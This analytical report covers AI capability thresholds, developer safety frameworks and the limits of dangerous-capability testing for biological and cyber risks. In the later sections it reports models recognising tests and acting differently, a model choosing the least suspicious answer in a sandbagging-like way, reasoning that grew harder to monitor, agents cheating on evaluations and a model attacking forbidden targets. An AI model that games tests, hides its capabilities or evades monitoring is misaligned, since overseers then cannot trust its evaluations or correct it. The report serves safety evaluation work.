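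An ability can also be dangerous even when a model scores low on it. For some abilities, any success is transformative and a higher success rate is a bonus. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues this about scientific breakthroughs. If a model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, a tester who makes six attempts has a 94% chance of seeing only failures, and will probably conclude that the model can't do it. Someone who makes 500 attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success.

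A single index can also hide an unusual skill. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* uses four scales instead of one, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI. A model trained heavily on biology could become dangerously capable in that field well before its overall score gave any reason to worry.

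Forecasts of average ability are still good enough to show roughly when a developer should start looking for a dangerous skill and have safeguards against it ready, but they are too imprecise to establish in advance that a run is safe. A forecast that a planned model will stay below a danger threshold deserves little confidence if the model is expected to be well beyond anything the developer has tested.

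### Testing at checkpoints

A developer can rely less on long forecasts by testing checkpoints during training, since it then has to predict only from each measurement to the next checkpoint. With the range of doubling times used above, the highest forecast of growth is about 3.2 times the lowest over a year, but only about 10% higher over a month. Those doubling times describe successive releases, and a model can improve much faster within a run, so the developer would have to space its checkpoints by the model's progress instead of by calendar time.

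Early checkpoints are hard to test because a half-trained model doesn't yet follow instructions or use tools well. A poor result may mean the ability is missing, or only that later training hasn't brought it out yet. Before testing, a developer could give a copy of each checkpoint a short round of further training, as the NVIDIA researchers did with their base models, and leave the main run untouched. The developer would still have to allow for a longer reinforcement learning stage adding more than the short round did, and for models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

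Tests also take time. METR's time horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and typically needs at least one or two weeks, including checks for agents that cheated. A reinforcement learning stage as short as the K2 Team's would end before such a test finished. A developer can pause training until the results arrive and pay for idle chips. If it keeps training, it has to set the stopping threshold low enough to allow for what the model learns in the meantime.

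## Danger thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

A test result from a checkpoint is useful only if the developer has decided how to respond to it. Developers set out these decisions in safety frameworks, which are published policies that name dangerous abilities and the protections each requires. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to define thresholds for severe risks. Koessler and colleagues note that the companies could base these thresholds on what a model can do, on estimates of risk or on other factors. Most companies have based theirs on what a model can do. California's law still lets each developer choose its own thresholds.

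### From a threat to a decision

Holden Karnofsky gives the clearest account of the reasoning behind a good threshold in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The paper starts from if-then commitments, in which a developer commits to having certain protections in place if a model has a certain ability, and to delaying its work if necessary. Karnofsky calls the ability a tripwire. Companies had by then published several tripwires with little explanation of how they chose them. Karnofsky didn't blame them, since thorough research could have taken years while models kept improving.

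He looked for abilities that could cause enormous harm, with either a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. If "nontrivial" means 2% and "substantial" means 20%, both thresholds equal an expected loss of $2 billion. The protections also have to be hard to put in place, because a company can add an easy one as soon as it sees a problem. AI-assisted fraud probably doesn't qualify, because banks would respond to the first losses by improving their fraud detection, which could reduce the danger before the damage became very large.

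Biological weapons qualify for a danger threshold because a model could supply expert knowledge to someone who has only basic scientific training and wants to start an epidemic. The warning sign is therefore a model's ability to guide a non-expert through producing and releasing a weapon.

The most direct test of this ability is what Karnofsky calls a limit eval, the hardest test that anyone could in principle run. An amateur would use the model to complete a safe task that is as difficult as making the weapon. Because this is slow and expensive, developers begin with cheaper tests, such as questions about biological weapons. These tests work if they measure something the model would need for the limit eval. A model that can't answer the questions is very unlikely to get an amateur through the real work, but a high score means only that the developer needs a harder test. If a model passes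 the limit eval too, Karnofsky thinks the developer should assume it may well have the dangerous ability, because no practical test could then show otherwise.

The developer also needs a safety margin, since training continues between tests. Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, included a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. A model should trigger the alarm while it would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. Anthropic also tested its models again each time effective compute had grown fourfold, so a model that just avoided the alarm at one test would still need 1.5 times as much effective compute at the next test to reach that level.

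How much time that leaves depends on the speed of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, the fourfold growth between tests would take:

12 × ln 4 / ln 9 ≈ 7.6 months

The remaining factor of 1.5 would take only about 2.2 months. A company that waited for the second test before improving its security might not finish in time.

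Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024, saying the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This put the burden of proof in the right place, because an unclear result now counted against the model. But outsiders could no longer check the margin against a fixed number.

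The last step is the decision, which Anthropic has already had to make about known weapons. Its policy calls for filters that block dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users exempt from the filters, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security for the model's weights. These protections let the company keep training and selling the model.

### How the wordings differ

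Small differences in wording can change when a threshold is reached. The table compares the biological thresholds that Karnofsky quoted from three companies in December 2024 with the two in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. That version took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2.

| Policy | Who gets help | What the model helps them do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
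| Google DeepMind, 2024 | A non-expert | Develop known biological threats | "Other means" |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course | Create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat | No stated baseline |
| OpenAI, 2024 (alternative route) | An expert | Develop a new kind of threat | No stated baseline |
| Anthropic, 2024 | At first, attackers without a state behind them | Deliberately cause catastrophic harm | Search engines and textbooks |
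| Anthropic, 2026, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon, and use it | No stated baseline |
| Anthropic, 2026, new weapons | A well-funded team | Develop a weapon that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19 | The best AI models of 2023 |

The person in the second column affects when a threshold is reached, because a beginner needs more help than a graduate. A model might be able to guide someone with a biology degree but not someone who took one introductory course, so a threshold that mentions only the beginner would be reached later.

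The choice of baseline matters more over time. If a company compares its new model with everything else people can use, including its rivals' recent models, each model may add only a little to what was already available, so none would cross the threshold even as the total danger grew. Anthropic avoids this problem for new weapons by comparing its models with a world that has only the AI of 2023.

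None of the companies attached a number to words such as "significantly" or "meaningfully". Suppose 20% of novices in a trial complete a task without the model and 30% do so with its help. One reader could call that a modest gain of 10 percentage points, and another could say the model raised the success rate by half. Karnofsky warned that vague tripwires like these would leave too much room for interpretation once models did well on the easy tests.

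Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, which it revised in May 2026, is more concrete. A model crosses it if a team with, say, millions of dollars and several recent PhDs could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred such people. This gives testers a clear standard of comparison, but they can't fully test a model against it because designing a new pathogen to see whether the model can help would itself be dangerous.

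The companies also set thresholds for different dangers. Besides the two kinds of weapon, Anthropic has thresholds for automated research and for AI systems that could sabotage important work. It has no threshold for cyberattacks, although it filters risky cyber requests. OpenAI does have one, so a model's hacking skills could place it at the top of OpenAI's scale without crossing any threshold in Anthropic's policy.

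### The clauses that stop training

Frameworks are much stricter about releasing a model than about training one. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. If a model reaches the lower level, High, OpenAI will not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches the higher level, Critical, OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards to use.

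OpenAI can continue training a Critical model only if its safeguards are good enough, so this requirement acts as a stop clause when they are not.

Anthropic once made a broader promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that the 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. The promise remained through several revisions, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without sufficient safeguards.

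In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed this general promise. The current version commits the company to delay training in only two situations. Both involve a model that can automate AI research, and both depend on what competitors are doing.

| Policy | Condition for release | Condition for training |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to February 2026 | Adequate safeguards | Adequate safeguards, or a pause |
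| Anthropic, since February 2026 | A published plan for each threshold, and the company's judgement that the benefits justify the risks | The same judgement, with a promise to delay only in the two situations above |
| OpenAI, High | Sufficient safeguards | The rule is about release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Sufficient safeguards | Sufficient safeguards during development |

Suppose a checkpoint test shows that a half-trained model could help a team design a new pathogen. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to stop training unless its safeguards were adequate. Under the 2026 policy, it would extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying ways of making such a weapon and share recommendations with policymakers. It might also stop training, but it hasn't promised to. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it may pause in cases the policy doesn't cover,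 and it now says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

The rewrite added a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. At least 200 employees receive the report unredacted. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. If their argument relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body.

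These duties make it harder for the company to take a large risk quietly. They are a weak substitute for a stop clause, because the company can explain a decision to continue in a report just as easily as a decision to stop. A company can still hold back without such a clause, as Anthropic did when it delayed pretraining its next model in late 2026. But a rival or a government could not have predicted from the policy when Anthropic would delay.

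### Limits stated as risk

Other dangerous industries often set a limit on the harm itself. Koessler and colleagues call this a risk threshold, meaning the probability and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, operators generally have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

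A simple calculation shows how an AI developer could use a limit of this kind. All the numbers here are invented:

extra attacks per year = attempts × share that get past safeguards × added chance of success

Suppose that ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and that full use of a model would raise each group's chance of success by one percentage point. Without safeguards, the model would cause 0.1 extra attacks a year, or one every ten years. If filters stop 99% of the groups from getting help, the figure falls to 0.001, or one every 1,000 years. A developer whose limit is one extra attack every 10,000 years would need filters that stop 99.9% of the groups.

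Filters don't help if someone steals the weights. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that all ten groups get a stolen copy with no filters. This adds another 0.001 attacks a year:

0.01 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.001

On these numbers, training alone would exceed the limit unless better security cut the yearly chance of theft to 0.1%. Whether a given ability is acceptable could therefore depend on how good the company's security is.

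The calculation also shows why developers seldom state such limits. Nobody knows how many groups would try, or how much a model would help them. If the number of attempts could be anywhere from 1 to 100, and the added chance of success from 0.1 to 10 percentage points, the highest risk estimate is 10,000 times the lowest. A company that wanted to continue could easily find defensible inputs that put its estimate under the limit. Koessler and colleagues list this temptation to produce low estimates among the main arguments against risk thresholds.

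Choosing a limit is also a moral decision, because it involves deciding how to weigh the benefits of AI against possible deaths, how to treat uncertainty about both, and how much to spend on safety. A company that published its limit would be telling the public what chance of a catastrophe it was willing to impose on them. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to make this choice.

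They recommend that companies use risk limits mainly to help decide where to put capability thresholds. In the example above, a developer with 99% effective filters could work backwards from its limit. Leaving theft aside, it could tolerate a model that raised each group's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points:

10 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0001

The developer would then look for a test that could detect when a model gave that much help. The risk estimate would still be poor, but the developer would have to write down its assumptions, and others could challenge them. Koessler and colleagues would not base the decision on the estimate alone, but they think risk thresholds should play a more direct part if estimates become more reliable.

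### Judging the safeguards as well

The calculation gives some support to Amodei's view that danger depends on safeguards and careful training as well as on ability. A capability score measures only ability, but a developer can base a safety case on all three.

Anthropic's early policies listed the controls required at each danger level, but the company came to find fixed lists too rigid for future models. Its recommendations for the whole industry now ask for a strong argument instead. For known weapons, a developer should argue that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the developer's products or by stealing the model weights. The developer can choose its own safeguards as long as the argument is sound.

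Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a long argument of this kind about misalignment, which means a model acting on aims its developers didn't intend. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong capabilities they can use covertly. It then claims that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely. Further claims concern safeguards, such as whether Anthropic would catch a misaligned model before it caused catastrophic harm.

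Four lines of evidence support the claim about hidden misalignment: experience with earlier Anthropic models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misaligned models, an examination of how the company trained its current models, and an assessment of how those models behave. Suppose each would fail to reveal a badly misaligned model one time in five. If the failures were unrelated, all four would fail together only about once in 625 cases:

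0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016

But the failures could easily be related. A model that recognises tests might have fooled its assessors, and earlier models might have fooled them in the same way. In the worst case, four lines of evidence would be little better than one. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Before training, a safety case has to rest on experience with earlier models and knowledge of the planned training process. This evidence is weakest for an unusually large run because abilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale, which Anthropic also lists as a limitation. A developer could first make a case for training only up to the next checkpoint, then add evidence from that checkpoint before continuing.

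The most serious objection is that a company both writes the argument and judges whether it is convincing, which leaves more room for motivated reasoning than a test score fixed in advance. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and would ultimately prefer third parties to judge the arguments. For now it requires outside review of a Risk Report only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review.

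A capability threshold and a safety case can work together. The threshold would be set at a fairly low score, and reaching it would oblige the developer to produce a safety case. Training would wait until someone accepted that case. The developer then couldn't dismiss the score, but could still train a capable model if it had excellent safeguards. Anthropic's current policy includes thresholds and safety arguments, but for biological weapons it doesn't require training to wait until the argument is accepted.

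### The first models that OpenAI rated Critical

On November 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra for security researchers. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level. It was the second such rating, after OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September.

A model can reach this level in two ways, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*. It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on difficult targets when given only a general goal.

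On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before, from several days of test results and expert opinions. The Next Web reported that OpenAI then isolated its test environments, limited Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of the weights and monitored every run in which the model acted as an agent. Astra work that didn't meet these standards had to stop.

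OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1. The "cannot rule out" rule therefore gave 25 more days of protection than waiting for confirmation would have, which is a reason to act on an unclear result. However, the warning came when Astra already existed, too late to inform the decision to start training. Every earlier OpenAI model had been rated High or lower.

The evidence for the rating was strong in some respects. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them. Researchers did this on a larger scale with GPT-6 Cyber, finding 81 serious unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026). They also built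 working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, 588 of them previously unknown. A July study with an earlier OpenAI model had produced less than a fifth as many working Linux attacks.

One of Karnofsky's proposed tripwires was the ability to dramatically speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new flaws. A fivefold increase in four months is at least a good reason to ask whether a model has crossed it. The increase doesn't measure the model's improvement exactly, because the two studies may also have differed in effort.

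Other evidence was less clear. Riley reports that neither Astra nor GPT-6 Cyber got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges. The Linux attacks also require an attacker who already has ordinary access to the machine. And OpenAI says Astra can work "without a person guiding each step", which is a lower standard than needing no human help. OpenAI could have used any of these points to argue for a rating of High instead of Critical, but it chose the more cautious reading.

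The rating led to tighter controls on development and release, but OpenAI still released both models. It launched Astra in September. It offered GPT-6 Cyber first to a small group of approved customers for work such as testing defences by attacking them, with more customers to follow within weeks. This is consistent with the framework, which requires sufficient safeguards for models at the Critical level but doesn't ban them.

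GPT-6 Cyber also shows that a more capable model can be less dangerous. After the Hugging Face hack in July, OpenAI trained the new model to attack only what a researcher has authorised, and built a test in which the model gets a difficult task surrounded by easy targets that are off limits. With no safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked a forbidden target in 0.07% of runs. Its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, did so in 5.51% of runs, although OpenAI had rated that model only High.

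OpenAI observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber when it gave the model safety instructions. This is encouraging evidence about one kind of accident, from a test modelled on an incident the company already knew about. The instructions give no protection against a thief or dishonest customer who deliberately uses the model to attack someone. The model's greater skill makes that danger worse, and safety then depends on who can get access to the model.

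One safeguard also weakened as ability grew. According to InfoQ, Astra's system card reports that the model's written reasoning became substantially harder for people to monitor. OpenAI was relying on monitoring during development at the time. A safety case would have had to address this decline, which a cyber score would not have revealed.

Critical is the highest rating on OpenAI's scale. A later model could be several times better at cyberattacks than one already rated Critical and would get the same rating, so the framework as written has no higher cyber threshold that would require OpenAI to do more. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company began rewriting the framework in August because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023. In November, Critical was still OpenAI's highest rating.

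## Whether tests can show that a threshold has been crossed

OpenAI could rate Astra Critical because its testers had seen the model build working attacks. Nobody can do the same for biological weapons, because the final proof would be a real pathogen. Developers rely on safer tests instead, but these don't clearly show whether a model has crossed even the lower of Anthropic's two biological thresholds, the one for known weapons. Anthropic has protected its strongest models since May 2025 as if they could help people make such weapons, but it wrote in the Mythos 5.1 system card in September 2026 that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes that threshold.

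### What a failed test leaves open

A model that completes a task can do it, but one that fails doesn't necessarily lack the ability. The testers may have given it poor tools or too little time, or the model may have refused to try.

Some invented numbers show how lopsided the evidence is. Suppose testers think there is a 40% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, their test will reveal this 60% of the time. If it doesn't, the test will wrongly suggest that it does 2% of the time. The chance that the model has the ability is then:

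after a success: (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.02) ≈ 95%

after a failure: (0.4 × 0.4) / (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.98) ≈ 21%

If testers get the model to show the ability, it almost certainly has it, but if they fail, there is still about a 20% chance that it does. Better testing mainly makes failures more informative. If testers could reveal the ability 90% of the time when a model has it, a failure would lower that chance to about 6%.

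This reasoning applies when the test is about as hard as causing the real harm. Most biological tests are easier. As Karnofsky argued, it is reassuring when a model fails an easier test, but passing one is little evidence that the model is dangerous. Models now pass the easy tests, so developers need harder ones, and failing those is much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common approaches. The one that takes the fewest resources is to compare a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. This can clear a small model that scores lower on everything, but not a frontier model that scores higher than all its predecessors. The second approach is to test whether a model removes a bottleneck identified by experts, such as most would-be attackers' lack of laboratory skill, though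 the experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck. The third is to simulate much of the threat in a trial like Karnofsky's limit eval, which compares novices with and without the model. A simulation needs the fewest assumptions about which step matters, but takes a lot of time and people.

### High scores on stand-in tasks

Anthropic's automated tests for known biological weapons show that the easier tests leave little room for higher scores. The table compares the results for Mythos 5.1 with the scores that Anthropic had said would be notable.

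| What the test covers | Notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to obtain a virus, first task | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| The same, second task | Above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that gets past gene-synthesis companies' checks | All criteria met for all 10 pathogens | All criteria met for 1 of 10 |

The model scored more than two and a half times the experts' average on the virology questions, so the questions can no longer rule out a dangerous ability. They could still show whether one model knows more virology than another, but only roughly. When Anthropic updated the test, Opus 5 went from scoring slightly above Mythos 5 to slightly below it.

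The DNA test is the only one in the table that Mythos 5.1 clearly failed, and Anthropic plans to drop it. The company increasingly doubts that the results indicate whether the designs would work biologically. If it is right, neither a pass nor a failure on this test is strong evidence about the danger.

Researchers call a test saturated once models have reached its ceiling. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research are saturated. METR's time-horizon tasks had the same problem with Mythos Preview, leaving an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for the model's time horizon, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. A developer can write harder questions about viruses, but they don't directly measure what someone could do in a laboratory, which is where the danger lies.

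### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured laboratory work directly. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups attempted five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The models' safety filters were switched off, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

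The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So the result is compatible with AI making novices anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely to succeed.

The interval is this wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

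Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They then pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

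The trial is good evidence that test scores overstate how much a model helps a novice. The models already outperformed experts on biology benchmarks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Participants' reports help explain the gap. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching someone. The models also often got genetic sequences and materials wrong, which a novice would struggle to notice.

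The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived on day 28 of 39. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 more than 14 months after the trial ended, and a model that makes fewer mistakes with genetic sequences might help on the task where the older ones failed. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. But that difference between the trial and a real attack stays about the same from year to year, while the models keep improving.

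Trials like this are also slow. The results came out almost six months after the last session, and by then the tested models were no longer the newest. A developer that has paused training to test a checkpoint can't wait that long.

### When a model does less than it can

The same model can get very different scores depending on how hard the testers work, as the 29-point gap between two setups for Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed. Safety training makes this worse in biology, because a model that refuses to discuss viruses will do badly on a virology test, even though a thief with the weights could train the refusals away. Anthropic therefore ran several of its tests on an earlier, "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. This version still refused occasionally. Anthropic also thinks some of the faults its experts found, such as over-optimistic plans,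 may be worse in this version than in the finished model, so removing the refusals can make a model look less able in other ways.

Test scores also depend on how much is spent on running the model. On one of Anthropic's tests, which involved designing RNA, people worked for up to two or three hours. Mythos 5.1 had a million tokens, which would cost a customer about $50. A well-funded team could easily pay for many times as many, so the score may understate what such a team would get from the model.

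A harder problem arises when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic looked for this in May 2026 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into readable text. Robo Rhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026) reports that Claude suspected a test in 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, the software tasks mentioned earlier, in 16% of cases in a test involving destructive coding, and in under 1% of real use. The translations may contain errors, and a model can suspect a test without behaving differently. Still, the gap between these rates suggests that the tool detected a real difference between tests and real use.

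How much a test underestimates the danger depends on how often the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model would help with 10% of dangerous requests in real use but never helps when it suspects a test. If it suspected 26% of tests, the testers would measure a rate of 7.4%, which is too low but would still worry them. If it suspected 99% of tests, they would measure 0.1% and probably conclude that the model was safe.

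A model could also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In one test of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw the model consider several answers and submit the one that looked least suspicious. The model's stated reason was to avoid looking as if it had cheated, and it wasn't trying to hide how capable it was. Anthropic found the pattern concerning and hadn't seen it in earlier models, though they may have had fewer chances to cheat. A single case can't show how common this is, but here the model chose its answer based on how the testers would react. A model that can do this to avoid suspicion of cheating could also do it to hide its capabilities.

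Testers have often looked for signs of both problems in a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less useful. None of the suspicion that Anthropic's tool found appeared in Claude's written reasoning, so a tester who discarded every run in which Claude mentioned a test would still have kept all the runs in which the tool found suspicion. Counting such mentions can also overestimate suspicion. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of findings on Mythos Preview, reports that the model remarked on being tested about 30% more often than Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed this mostly to more refusals and a change in how the model worded them. For the main examples in a later audit, Anthropic chose runs in which the model didn't mention a test, and acknowledged that this was far from enough. OpenAI has a similar problem with Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the company's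 earlier models.

### The judgement on new weapons

Anthropic's higher threshold, for help with designing new weapons, is even harder to test. Automated tests cover only parts of that work, so deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold depends heavily on experts' opinions. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

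The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 in September disagreed sharply. On a scale from 0 to 4, biology experts gave its help a median score of 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. With so few experts, the overall impression can depend heavily on whom the company asks.

Another exercise came closer to testing the threshold as written, which is that a model can replace a world-leading specialist. Five teams, each made up of a biologist and someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were not. The graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from teams with a specialist, and the best team without one beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests that the model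 made up for much of the missing expertise. But every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how well the biologists would have done without it.

Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold. It found that the model had few new ideas and poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch. About two weeks later, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5, which had not improved on several of these weaknesses. The argument is reasonable, but it is less reassuring about the kind of team the threshold describes, because a team with several PhDs is more likely than most people to catch the mistakes.

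In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. In an exercise about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model. But no plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work.

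Mowshowitz agrees with the decision because the gains were modest, but he objects that nobody has said what higher number would have crossed the threshold. He also expects a later model to improve suddenly when someone finds a way around the weaknesses that hold current models back. He isn't convinced that these tests will catch that jump in advance.

His doubt is well founded for decisions about whether to train a model. Anthropic's case depends on a few weaknesses in the model, and better judgement alone might remove several of them at once. If that happened, the scores of earlier models would have given little warning. Tests of the new model might still detect the change, because graders would probably notice if its plans became far more feasible. That could be soon enough to restrict the model's release, but too late to decide whether to train it.

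### Two ways to treat an unclear result

A developer that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can act as if it has, or carry on until someone shows that it has. Anthropic chose the first policy for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold for known weapons but had improved on related tasks. Anthropic decided to prepare stronger protections for its next and most advanced model before it knew whether they were necessary.

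Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor, and some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed the stronger protections but could not rule it out, so it switched them on. They included filters aimed at biological weapons, limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems, and a requirement that two people approve some actions. Anthropic was still testing the model when it released it, and said it might return to the weaker protections if the results allowed. It also observed that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it.

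More than a year later, it was still unclear whether Opus 4 gave novices dangerous help. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had used the model within weeks of its release, but even that trial was too small to show whether it did. If Anthropic had waited for proof, it might have left its models without the stronger protections for all that time.

Acting early also has drawbacks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because harmful requests can look like ordinary research. Students and scientists lost a useful tool because Anthropic wanted to prevent misuse by a very small number of people. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how, by November, the company had reduced this problem by letting biomedical research organisations apply for Mythos 5.2,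 the version with fewer restrictions.

A developer with protections in place has less reason to find out what the model can do. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching protections exist. Safety then depends on those protections, which can fail unnoticed. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 an eleven-month gap in its filters that it had not spotted earlier.

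The right policy also depends on which precaution the developer is considering. After the failed test in the example above, there was still a 21% chance that the model had the dangerous ability. A precaution is worthwhile in that case if the harm it would prevent is more than about 4.7 times its cost. Better security and filters could easily meet that condition. Cancelling a large training run costs much more, so a developer with an unclear result could reasonably secure the weights and continue training.

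Anthropic gave Mythos 5 extra biological safeguards although it judged the model to be below the threshold for new weapons. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a forum post from June 2026, proposes making such steps official. Developers would keep the existing thresholds as red lines and add warning levels between them, based on which bottlenecks a model has reduced. This would make a developer's response easier to predict, but testers would still have to agree on whether a model had reduced a bottleneck.

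### The case for imperfect tests

Tests have still led to sensible decisions. In 2025 they showed that Claude Sonnet 4 had improved only modestly and was well short of the threshold, so Anthropic could apply the stronger protections to Opus 4 alone. Without tests, a developer would have to treat all its models as dangerous or none of them. Mowshowitz, who describes the decision process as gathering data and then going by "vibes", thinks it produces good decisions most of the time.

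The errors are also becoming easier to measure. Once testers know how often a model suspects a test, they can compare its behaviour in those runs with its behaviour in the rest. They can make a model's failures more informative by putting more effort into elicitation, and learn more from small trials by recording each step people complete. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the number of people who finished showed almost nothing, but the step-by-step record showed a modest, fairly consistent advantage for the AI group.

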